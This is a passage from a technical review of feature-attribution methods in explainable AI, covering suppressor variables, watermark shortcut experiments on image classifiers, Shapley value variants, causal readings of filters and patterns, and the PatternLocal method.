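| Remove the useful feature | 1.25 | 50% |

In the general formulas that Wilming and colleagues derived, removing x₂ raises the error by α²c²s₁², and shuffling it raises the error by twice as much. A method that gives x₂ a high score will therefore look faithful in such a test, while one that gives it zero will seem to have missed a relevant feature.

Shuffling a feature does more damage than removing it because shuffling adds new noise, while removal only leaves the existing noise uncancelled. In the blood-pressure example, shuffling the ages might assign an age of 30 to a healthy 70-year-old with a reading of 130. The model would then compute an excess of 20 points and diagnose the disease. Its error would rise even though age carries no information about who is ill. The altered record is also implausible, because age and blood pressure vary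 together in the real data and shuffling changes only age.

Retraining the model after each removal doesn't help either. The best classifier using only x₁ is right 87 per cent of the time, the same as the old classifier after x₂ is removed, because nothing else in the data can replace the information x₂ gave about the noise.

A removal test can rank the suppressor above a feature that does carry information. If we add a third feature, x₃ = 0.3·y plus independent noise with a variance of 1, which is only weakly associated with the target, the best classifier using all three features is right 97 per cent of the time. Removing x₃ and retraining lowers this by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas removing the suppressor, x₂, lowers it to about 88 per cent. A map that ranks x₃ above x₂, as the association property requires, would therefore do worse on the test than one with the reverse ranking.

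The test correctly shows that the model depends on x₂. But it cannot separate features that carry information about the answer from features that the model uses to remove noise from other features, because losing either kind makes the model's output worse. The patch-removal results on VGG-16 have the same limitation. PatternAttribution did well there, but the test couldn't show whether its maps left out the distractors, as the method was developed to do.

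## What do attribution maps of trained image classifiers respond to?

A removal test changes the image and keeps the network fixed. Researchers can also keep the image fixed and compare attribution maps from networks trained to rely on a visible feature with maps from networks trained not to. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with a watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. The maps highlighted the watermark almost as strongly when it gave no information about the animal as when it did.

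*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported a prominent success for attribution maps. It applied LRP to a classifier that recognised horses well. The map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse. The map had revealed a real fault. But the tag is conspicuous, and nobody had systematically checked whether a map would highlight it even for a network that ignored it.

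### Teaching a network the shortcut

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the class-linked version, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures have a watermark, a pale, translucent logo that covers part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal have the watermark, so it gives no information about the class. The third version has no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version.

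AUROC measures how well the networks separate the classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat picture, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

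The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the top row had learned the shortcut. They did better on pictures without any watermark, probably because its absence pushes every picture towards "cat" by a similar amount and so barely changes their ranking.

The attribution methods were Deconvolution (DeConvNet), integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. Unlike LRP-ε, LRP-αβ distributes positive and negative contributions separately, here with weights of 2 and −1. For comparison, the team also treated the raw image and the output of the Laplace edge filter as attribution maps.

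To measure how much a map highlights the watermark, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. The watermark covers 12 per cent of the image, so a ratio of 2 means that its pixels receive about 24 per cent of the total absolute score. They calculated the ratio for every test image with the watermark added, and for the same area of the image without it.

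Four hypotheses make different predictions:

- **Informativeness:** The value is high only for the class-linked networks. With a watermark in a fixed position, it should be similar whether the watermark is present or missing, since its absence is just as good a clue.
- **Suppression:** The balanced networks also give high values, though slightly lower ones, because they use the watermark to remove its effect on the pixels of the animal.
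- **Novelty:** The value is high only when a network that never saw a watermark in training meets one.
- **Visual salience:** The value is high for every network whenever the watermark is present.

Clark and colleagues also allowed for a mixture of these, or for something else entirely.

### The watermark lights up in every setting

The average values for watermarked pictures, with cats and dogs combined, were:

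| Method | Class-linked networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. The watermark's presence explained between 45 per cent (Deconvolution) and 67 per cent (LRP-ε) of the variance in the scores. Whether the training data was class-linked or balanced explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between images.

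The 3 per cent figure slightly understates how well the maps distinguish class-linked from balanced training, because half the pictures in the pool have no watermark and score close to 1 in either setting. Among watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the difference in training explains roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the variance in scores. That is still too little to tell from a single map, without a second network for comparison, which way the network was trained.

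The watermark also affected the networks in the right-hand column, which had never seen one in training. Their AUROC was 0.03 lower on the balanced set, where a random half of the pictures have a watermark, than on pictures without watermarks. The drop was 0.01 for the balanced networks and 0.07 for the class-linked ones. It is therefore correct for the maps to give the watermark some importance in the networks trained without it, and less in the balanced networks. But all five methods give it the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks, even though the class-linked networks depended on it most.

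Suppression doesn't explain the pattern either. Subtracting the watermark would have helped the balanced networks most, yet the watermark received the least importance in those networks.

### Swapping dark and light

The watermark is bright, and in the usual encoding bright pixels have high values. To separate brightness from visible structure, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 0 for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. This changes neither the picture nor the absolute value of the Laplace filter's output.

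This is close to the 2017 experiment, in which adding a constant to the inputs changed the map but not the prediction. Inverting replaces each input x with 1 − x. A network can compensate exactly if we reverse the signs of its first-layer weights and add their sum to each bias:

−w·(1 − x) + b + Σᵢ wᵢ = w·x + b

The gradient with respect to the new inputs is −g, so gradient × input gives

(1 − x) ⊙ (−g) = (x − 1) ⊙ g

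This is the map that Kindermans and colleagues got when they subtracted 1 from every pixel.

Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the inverted pictures instead of constructing such a counterpart, so the two sets of networks have different weights and may disagree on individual pictures. The new networks' AUROC scores were all within 0.01 of the originals', which makes a large change in what the networks had learned unlikely.

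With the new encoding, LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was missing, in all three settings. Integrated gradients did the same for the class-linked and balanced networks but showed no visible difference for the networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, as the edge filter does.

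We would expect this reversal from methods that multiply by the distance from zero. Suppose the average pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the watermark's pixels have 0.7, a ratio of 1.4, which matches the raw image's value. If the gradients are equal everywhere, gradient × input also gives the watermark 1.4 times the average attribution. After inversion, the watermark's pixels have a brightness of 0.3 while the average stays at 0.5, so the watermark gets only 0.6 times the average attribution.

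Deconvolution never multiplies by the pixel values. In an exact counterpart, its map would only change sign, and taking the absolute value removes that difference. LRP-αβ uses the pixel values only in its last step, when it divides each first-layer neuron's relevance among the pixels in a small window. The rule limits how much relevance each neuron can pass on, so the encoding mostly affects how that relevance is divided within the window. This probably explains why the two versions of LRP moved in opposite directions.

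"Salience" is therefore a misleading name for what drives integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. The watermark is equally conspicuous to a person in both encodings, but these methods assign it less importance when its pixel values are small. Clark and colleagues count high intensity as a form of salience and conclude that it matters more than edges for most of the methods. When the reference point is zero, this sensitivity to intensity is the same dependence on encoding described in 2017, now observed in ordinary trained networks.

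They set the reference point to zero for Gradient SHAP and left integrated gradients at the software's default, which is also normally zero according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). They did not try training images as reference points, which would have changed with the encoding. It would also help to report the accumulated gradients separately from the distance to the reference point, a split described in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025). If the gradients alone distinguished the class-linked networks from the others, the reference point would be hiding useful information.

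The group's published code, braindatalab's *debugging_xai*, has an option to scale the pixels from −1 to 1 instead, which would make mid-grey the zero point. The paper reports no results for this option.

### Brightening the whole picture

The task in a second experiment was to tell animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, not to detect edges. The inputs were each pixel's hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. Clark and colleagues adjusted the lightness values to average ½ in normal pictures, ⅓ in darkened ones and ⅔ in brightened ones. In the class-linked version, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

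The networks learned this shortcut even more thoroughly. AUROC fell from 0.97 on class-linked pictures to 0.64 on balanced ones.

For every method except Deconvolution, the lightness channel got more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whatever the training data. A dark picture was as strong a clue to "animal" as a bright one was to "vehicle", so a map of what the class-linked networks had learned should not show lightness as more important in one and less important in the other. Multiplying by the input again predicts this result. If the gradients are equal across channels and hue and saturation both average ½, lightness gets 0.75 times the average channel's importance in a darkened picture and 1.2 times in a brightened one.

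(Hue makes an odd input for such methods in any case. It is an angle on the colour wheel, so two nearly identical reds can have values close to 0 and close to 1.)

As one would hope, deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the class-linked networks. The other methods also partly reflected the training data, since the gap between dark and bright pictures was widest for those networks, especially with LRP-αβ.

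### Do other experiments agree?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the same kind of false alarm in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted hospital tags onto X-rays and other pictures. To check each network's reliance directly, they added the tag to new pictures and counted how often the prediction switched to the class linked with it. The prediction switched in more than 85 per cent of cases for the networks they classed as relying on an artefact, and in less than 10 per cent for the normal ones.

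They then compared the maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For networks that estimated age from hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.67 if the network relied on the tag and 0.46 if it did not. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it, so the tag stood out slightly more in the maps of the networks that ignored it. Those networks rarely changed their answer to the tag's class, which makes it harder to defend their maps by arguing that the tag affected the output.

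Maps can still contain information that people miss. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks that relied on an artefact and 100 that did not, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heat maps. On new networks, its accuracy was 80 per cent when the artefact was a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for added noise, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The pictures were simple shapes, and the classifier had many labelled examples of both kinds of network, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

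Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, got the more encouraging result that a watermark's importance in LRP maps followed what the networks had learned. They put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses, using a different share of watermarked zebra pictures for each network. LRP maps of watermarked test pictures began to show the watermark clearly once that share reached about 15 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed until the share passed 25 per cent.

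The two studies summarise their maps differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of each pixel's score before averaging. Hinns and Martens averaged the signed scores over the whole watermark first, so positive and negative scores cancelled. If two pixels on either side of an edge score 3 and −3, their average is 3 by the first method and 0 by the second. A watermark that produces strong scores of opposite sign will look important only by the first method. Neither team calculated the other's summary, so we don't know how much of the effect in the 2026 study would remain under the other method.

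The original horse example also favours the maps more than the 2026 results suggest. The classifier that relied on the tag was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image, rather than a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran LRP on a deep network, and its map highlighted the horse and rider. Cutting out the tag barely changed that network's decision. LRP therefore distinguished the two models, although this is a single comparison between very different kinds of model.

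No one seems to have published a reply to the 2026 study or a replication of it by early December 2026. A separate study of heart recordings, *Signal or noise* (2026), found that attribution maps depended only partly on what the networks had learned and varied between versions of the same model.

Clark and colleagues used one small type of convolutional network for each task and left every method at its default settings, as many users would. They did not test PatternNet or PatternAttribution, so we cannot tell from the study whether patterns would have helped. They also did not measure how much importance the cats and dogs received, which may have been as high as the watermark's. Some resemblance to an edge filter is expected, because the first layers of image classifiers usually detect edges.

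The results most undermine reading a single map as evidence of a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead proposes ranking image regions by their importance to three models and comparing the rankings. The models are the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as a patient's sex. A region that ranks high for all three then gives no reason to suspect a shortcut, but the user has to know which shortcut to look for and train two more models.

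## Should an explanation leave distractors out?

In the toy case from 2017, x₂ holds only noise, which the model subtracts from x₁ to recover y. For the input (4, 3), the output is 1. Whether the model uses x₂ depends on how we check. If we edit only x₂ in the data, from 3 to 5, the output falls to 4 − 5 = −1, so the model uses it. But if the noise itself rises to 5, x₁ also rises to 6, and the output is still 1.

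Haufe and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature or base a decision on it. The dispute over distractors is largely about which of these two changes an explanation should describe.

One side of the debate holds that an explanation should describe the function the model computes. That function subtracts x₂, so a map that gives x₂ a score of zero leaves out part of the calculation. An engineer who trusted such a map and disconnected the noise sensor would make the predictions worse.

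Haufe and colleagues answer that people rarely want to know only about the function a model computes. People use explanations to check models and data, make scientific discoveries, and decide what to change in the world. For example, a hospital may look for treatment targets among the features that a model uses to predict deaths in intensive care, but changing a suppressor would not help the patients.

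They therefore regard the statistical association property, which forbids crediting a feature unrelated to the target, as necessary for all these purposes. This requirement is too strong for one of the users they describe, a developer who wants to find every feature the model uses and delete the rest. If the explanation gave suppressors no credit, the developer would delete them and the model would lose accuracy.

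### An informative feature that the model ignores

The pattern view has its own awkward case. Let x₁ = y and x₂ = y + noise, and let the model simply output x₁. The filter is (1, 0), and the entries of the pattern are

a₁ = Cov(y, y) / Var(y) = 1

a₂ = Cov(y + noise, y) / Var(y) = 1

The pattern (1, 1) gives the second feature as much credit as the first, although the model ignores the second. If y = 2 and the noise is 1, the input is (2, 3) and the output is 2. Replacing the 3 with 300 would not change the output.

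The filter and the pattern are both correct, but they measure different things. The filter gives the change in the output when we raise one input by 1 and hold the others fixed. The pattern gives the average difference in an input between cases whose outputs differ by 1. In the toy case, x₂ has a filter value of −1 and a pattern value of 0. Here, its filter value is 0 and its pattern value is 1.

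The association property allows the credit that the pattern gives x₂ in this example, because x₂ is related to y even though the model ignores it. Another common axiom, stated in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, forbids this credit because it requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. But that axiom permits credit for noise that the model subtracts, which the association property forbids, so neither requirement implies the other.

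PatternAttribution avoids both errors in these two examples because it multiplies the filter by the pattern, entry by entry, which gives (1, 0) each time. However, x₂ then scores zero whether the model subtracts it or ignores it, and an engineer deciding which sensor to disconnect needs to distinguish these cases.

### The parallel dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values raise the same problem because a user has to choose how to fill in absent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the values interventional if the user treats the features as independent, and observational if the user accounts for the correlations in the data.

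Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version, using an example similar to the one above. The model outputs x₁, and the data contain another binary feature, x₂, that always equals x₁. When both are 1, the output is half a point above its average. The observational version splits this half point equally between the two features, although the model does not use x₂. The interventional version gives all of it to x₁.

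Janzing and colleagues justify this by separating the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, no matter how the features are related in the world. To find out what one number contributes, we should therefore change it and keep the others fixed, as in the edited data file.

Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the application. Their example of when to be "true to the model" is a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what would change the decision. They trained a logistic regression on loan data and reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional values.

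This result was almost inevitable, because in a logistic regression, resetting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional value. The test also measured only the model's prediction, so it doesn't show that an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

The "true to the data" example used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. The drug response was simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise, so the relevant genes were known. The fitted model was a lasso, which is linear and tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped.

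An elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to tune and fit, while calculating the observational values took six hours.

"True to the data" means something different here than it does for Haufe and colleagues. The table shows the score of x₂ in the two examples, assuming the signal and noise have zero mean and equal variance.

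| Method | x₂ is noise that the model subtracts, input (4, 3) | x₂ is informative but ignored, input (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, interventional Shapley | −3 | 0 |
| PatternNet | 0 | 2 |
| PatternAttribution | 0 | 0 |
| Observational Shapley | −0.5 | 0.75 |

Observational Shapley values credit x₂ both times, even when it is only noise.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. In the paper's simulated data, a reading of 140 means a 93 per cent chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only about 2 per cent after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Observational Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective. The reading is a collider, a variable with two causes, and holding a collider fixed creates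 an association between its causes.

The error can also reverse the sign of an informative feature's score. In another of their simulations, a high body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but its observational Shapley values suggest a lower risk.

Their remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as if someone had set their values instead of observing them. Setting the blood-sugar reading by hand would reveal nothing about the patient, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. Users of the method must know which variables cause which, and Martin and Haufe did not apply it to images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning. The method also measures importance for the target, and its definition does not include the model under study, so an auditor would get the same scores for any model trained on the same data, including one that ignores half the features.

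Martin and Haufe also accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, because two features may determine the target only in combination. A pattern could then be zero for both features.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) splits a feature's importance into separate numbers for what it contributes alone, what comes from interactions with other features, and what comes from statistical dependence on them.

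The Shapley dispute remains open. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy, and it lists several of the earlier papers under the opposite version from Chen and colleagues.

### What filters and patterns reveal about causes

Brain-imaging researchers had already worked out what a pattern or a filter can show about causes. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) distinguish encoding models, which predict brain activity from the experimental condition, from decoding models, which predict the condition from brain activity. A pattern belongs to an encoding model and a filter to a decoding model.

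A feature is relevant for encoding if it is statistically related to the condition, and for decoding if the best possible classifier gets worse without it. The causal conclusions this relevance supports also depend on the experiment. If researchers show a randomly chosen picture and then record the brain, the activity can be an effect of the picture but not a cause. Activity recorded before a movement can't be an effect of the movement, but it can be a cause.

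| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Activity after a stimulus | Activity before a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | an effect | possibly a cause |
| yes | no | an indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| no | yes | context, not an effect | context, not a cause |
| no | no | neither effect nor context | neither cause nor context |

"Context" means that the feature helps to interpret another feature, as the noise channel does in the toy case.

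Decoding alone cannot establish a feature's causal role in either kind of experiment. The toy case shows that a classifier may need a feature that the stimulus does not affect. A classifier may also not need every feature that the stimulus affects. For example, if the stimulus changes x₁, and x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁, then the stimulus also affects x₂, but x₂ adds no information about the stimulus once x₁ is known.

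Encoding alone is more useful. When the stimulus is randomised, it identifies every measured feature that the stimulus affects. When the activity precedes a response, it can rule out features as causes of that response but cannot confirm them, because something unmeasured may drive both the activity and the movement.

Knowing both whether a feature is related to the stimulus and whether a decoder needs it reveals more than knowing either alone. Weichwald and colleagues recorded EEG while people either rested or planned to reach for a target. Rhythms in some higher brain areas were related to the instruction, but a decoder did not need them. This suggests that the instruction affected those areas only through other brain activity. Weichwald and colleagues therefore see a decoder's reliance on uninformative features as useful evidence, provided that nobody mistakes it for an effect of the stimulus.

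The rules assume that researchers can detect every dependence, which is hard with limited data. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that features are independent only when the causal structure makes them so. The ignored-feature example breaks this assumption if x₁ equals y exactly. Even if the stimulus acts directly on both features, x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known, so the rules would wrongly classify x₂ as an indirect effect.

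A trained network is also not the best possible classifier, so a nonzero weight does not prove that a feature is needed. A linear pattern measures only correlation, and zero correlation rules out dependence only in special cases, such as when all the variables are jointly Gaussian.

The same distinction now appears in general-purpose software. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a package for the statistics language R, sorts importance methods by whether they measure a feature's association with the target on its own or given other features. The paper warns that neither kind of importance implies a causal effect.

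### A hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute

Haufe and colleagues apply the distinction to hiring. A regulator might find that a model gives a nonzero weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another feature.

Some invented numbers show that the two can look identical from inside the model. Let B be 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and let the model compute

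rating = test score − 10 × B

In one company, both groups perform equally well, but the test overrates group B by 10 points, so the model learns to subtract the error. In another company, the test is fair, but managers have always rated group B 10 points too low, and the model learns to copy them. A third company uses the inflated test and doesn't give the model the attribute.

| Company | Weight on B | Average rating of group B compared with the others |
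|---|---|---|
| Inflated test, model corrects it | −10 | equal |
| Fair test, model copies biased managers | −10 | 10 points lower |
| Inflated test, model never sees B | none | 10 points higher |

The first two companies have the same model, so any attribution method that uses only the model, one applicant and a fixed reference point will produce the same map for both. The pattern differs between them, because B is unrelated to the rating in the first company and negatively related to it in the second. If a regulator ordered the first company to drop the attribute, that company would end up in the third company's position, with a bias it did not have before.

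An audit of the weights would also pass the third company. Chen and colleagues mention this case as a use for observational Shapley values, which can credit a feature that the developers left out of the model. In a mortality model, these values assigned importance to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with inputs such as waist size.

Patterns do not show whether a model is fair. The 10-point gap in the second company could also reflect a real difference in performance, and if the managers' ratings are the only record, the data look the same either way. A zero covariance shows only that the groups have the same average rating.

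The weight still matters to some people. An applicant to either of the first two companies may ask whether their rating would have been different if they had ticked the other box and had the same test score. It would have differed by 10 points. If a rule forbids any use of the attribute in the calculation, both companies break it.

Wilming and colleagues describe a harmless medical version, in which a model subtracts the normal level of a disease marker for each sex, as the blood-pressure model did for age.

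### Defining the question first

Haufe and colleagues blame this confusion on researchers' habit of inventing an algorithm first and then looking for uses. LIME, for example, came without a definition of the features it should highlight, so in practice whatever it highlights counts as important.

One proposal is to first find out what users need to know and turn that need into a formal requirement. Only then would researchers design a method, prove what they can about it, and test it on data where the answer is known. A regulator checking for discrimination, a doctor checking that a model relies on real biology, and a developer removing unused features would have different requirements, and probably different methods.

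A formal definition can also show that the available data are not enough to answer a question. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on recourse, which means finding the smallest changes that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. After defining the problem precisely, Karimi and colleagues could prove that solving it generally requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which observational data alone cannot supply.

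Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal test can show that a definition captures what the user meant, so they rely on consensus among people from different fields. Their association property shows how a definition can miss what the user meant, since it rules out credit for features that matter only in combination.

No one outside the group seems to have directly rebutted their paper by early December 2026. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues share part of the diagnosis in a position paper that lists unclear problem formulations among the reasons explanations rarely affect real work. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would keep technical analysis of models but drop the claim that it explains anything about the world. Haufe is a co-author, so this is not an independent verdict.

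Other formal definitions favour the model's side. Singh and Cyras, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, call an explanation sound if the model behaves as the explanation implies. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev want explanations with a logical guarantee of soundness and no redundant parts. If an explanation must contain enough of the input to guarantee the output, it needs both features in the toy case, since x₁ = 4 is compatible with any output until we know x₂. The association property is just as precise, but it forbids giving x₂ any credit.

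## Can the pattern idea be extended to non-linear models and internal concepts?

PatternNet and PatternAttribution fit a pattern to every neuron and chain the patterns together, and this chaining caused many of their problems. Several later methods keep the covariance but use it only once, between an output and the features. Multiplying by a covariance matrix once still makes different maps more similar, but far less than a long chain does.

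Another obstacle is that the weight-to-pattern conversion requires a single set of weights that holds for every input, which a non-linear model does not have.

### A separate linear model for each input

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, get around this by explaining one prediction at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, has two steps:

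1. Fit a linear surrogate, a simple model ỹ = w·x that imitates the network near the input under study. LIME, a version of SHAP or the plain gradient can supply the weights w.
2. Take the real training inputs, give more weight to those close to the input under study, and regress their features on the surrogate's output ỹ.

With a penalty λ on large scores, the regression has the solution

aᵢ = Cov_π(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var_π(ỹ) + λ)

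where π is the closeness weighting. Apart from λ, this is the brain-imaging formula with local covariances in place of global ones. The penalty is supposed to stabilise the regression when few training inputs are nearby. In this version, however, it divides every score by the same number, so it can't change their relative sizes. A lasso penalty, which the method also allows, can set individual scores to zero.

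The formula assumes that the features and ỹ both have a mean of zero over the weighted data. If the user centres them first, the regression passes the 2017 shift test, because adding a constant to every input changes neither the covariances nor the distances between inputs. The surrogate may still fail the test because, for images, LIME switches patches off by replacing them with a reference value that has to be chosen, whereas the gradient needs no reference value.

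Regressing on the true label instead of the surrogate would be simpler, but the map would then explain the task rather than the model. Two networks that disagreed about an input would get the same explanation for it.

Using the surrogate's output still doesn't fully tie the map to the model. In the earlier case, x₁ = y, x₂ = y + noise, and the model outputs x₁. A linear model is its own surrogate, so with a wide neighbourhood and no penalty, PatternLocal returns the ordinary pattern, (1, 1), which gives x₂ full credit even though the model ignores it.

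### Cancelling the noise feature

In the earlier example with three features, the class depends on whether two signals, s and t, have the same sign, and d is a distractor:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = t − d, x₃ = d

The gradient is proportional to w = (t, s, s − t), so it usually credits the noise feature x₃. The three weights are not independent of each other, however:

w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = t − s + (s − t) = 0

The distractor enters x₁ with a plus sign, x₂ with a minus sign and x₃ with a plus sign. The covariance of x₃ with the surrogate's output is therefore

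Cov(x₃, ỹ) = Var(d) · (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0

and x₃ gets no credit. The same identity removes d from the other two covariances. If s and t have a variance of 1, they come to w₁ and w₂. For s = 2 and t = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3) and PatternLocal's map is proportional to (−1, 2, 0).

In the simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, PatternLocal's score for x₃ was almost zero, as the derivation predicts.

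### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

This derivation has a gap because it uses the covariances of the whole dataset, whereas the method requires covariances weighted by closeness. The two agree only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to include practically all the data.

In a very narrow neighbourhood, the weighting determines how much the inputs vary. It treats all directions alike, so the weighted data vary about equally in every direction, which is when filter and pattern coincide. Narrowing the neighbourhood therefore turns the pattern back into the gradient. The table shows how fast this happens for s = 2 and t = −1, with Gaussian weighting and three Gaussian variables, each with a variance of 1. The scores are scaled so that x₂ always gets 2.

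| Standard deviation of the weighting | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.78 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 | 2 | 2.22 |
| Plain gradient | −1 | 2 | 3 |

At a width of 1, which is less than the spread of x₁ itself, the noise feature gets twice the credit of x₁.

A wide neighbourhood does no harm here because the distractor affects the features in the same way everywhere. If its effect varied by region, a wide neighbourhood would average over the differences, and the cancellation would again be incomplete. The user has to choose a width narrow enough for the data to be alike and wide enough for the covariances to reflect the noise.

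### Tetris shapes and brain lesions

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on a version of XAI-TRIS, the benchmark built from Tetris shapes, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each problem. PatternLocal gave the best maps in the XOR problem and in the problem with moving shapes, except when the shapes moved over smoothed noise. In that case, it beat the other explanation methods by a wide margin, but the Sobel and Laplace edge filters did as well or better.

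The result on moving shapes is encouraging because PatternNet and PatternAttribution had done badly on them. A pattern from nearby images can follow a shape to some extent, which a single average over all the training data cannot do. The comparison with the two older methods is indirect because the experiment did not include them.

Another experiment tested whether suppressors explain PatternLocal's advantage. It kept the signal strength in the XOR problem constant and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise, which creates suppressors. Every other method's maps got worse, while PatternLocal's stayed about equally good.

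But PatternLocal also did better than the other methods when the noise was independent and there were no suppressors to remove. Covariance probably helps in that case because the pixels of a shape brighten and darken together across the training images, so multiplying by their covariance strengthens them relative to isolated background pixels.

The tuning also makes these results less informative about ordinary use. For every combination of problem and signal strength, the researchers ran 200 trials per method to find the settings whose maps came closest to the true shapes on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, including the width of its neighbourhood, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none. For integrated gradients, they adjusted the number of steps and the integration scheme but not the reference point, which often matters more. They avoided circularity by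 scoring the tuned methods on new images. But someone with a real problem has no true map to tune against, and the table above shows how much attribution a noise feature can keep if the width is wrong.

The brain scans with artificial lesions were harder. Each scan has 16,384 pixels and only 2,500 scans were available for training, so PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of pixels instead of single pixels. "Distance" is again how far the scores would have to move to match the lesions. The last two columns cover only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

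| Method | Distance, all scores | Share on lesions, all scores | Distance, high scores | Share on lesions, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1% | 0.102 | 17.3% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9% | 0.196 | 2.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% | 0.166 | 46.2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 10.2% | 0.158 | 44.6% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 6.7% | 0.171 | 19.6% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4% | 0.185 | 0.0% |

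With all scores included, PatternLocal beat only LIME and did worse than both edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to compare only high scores, because people look mainly at the brightest regions and many middling patches add up to a large error. In that comparison, PatternLocal had the shortest distance, about 18 pixels. It also selected fewer patches per scan than LIME, 2.5 instead of 4.5.

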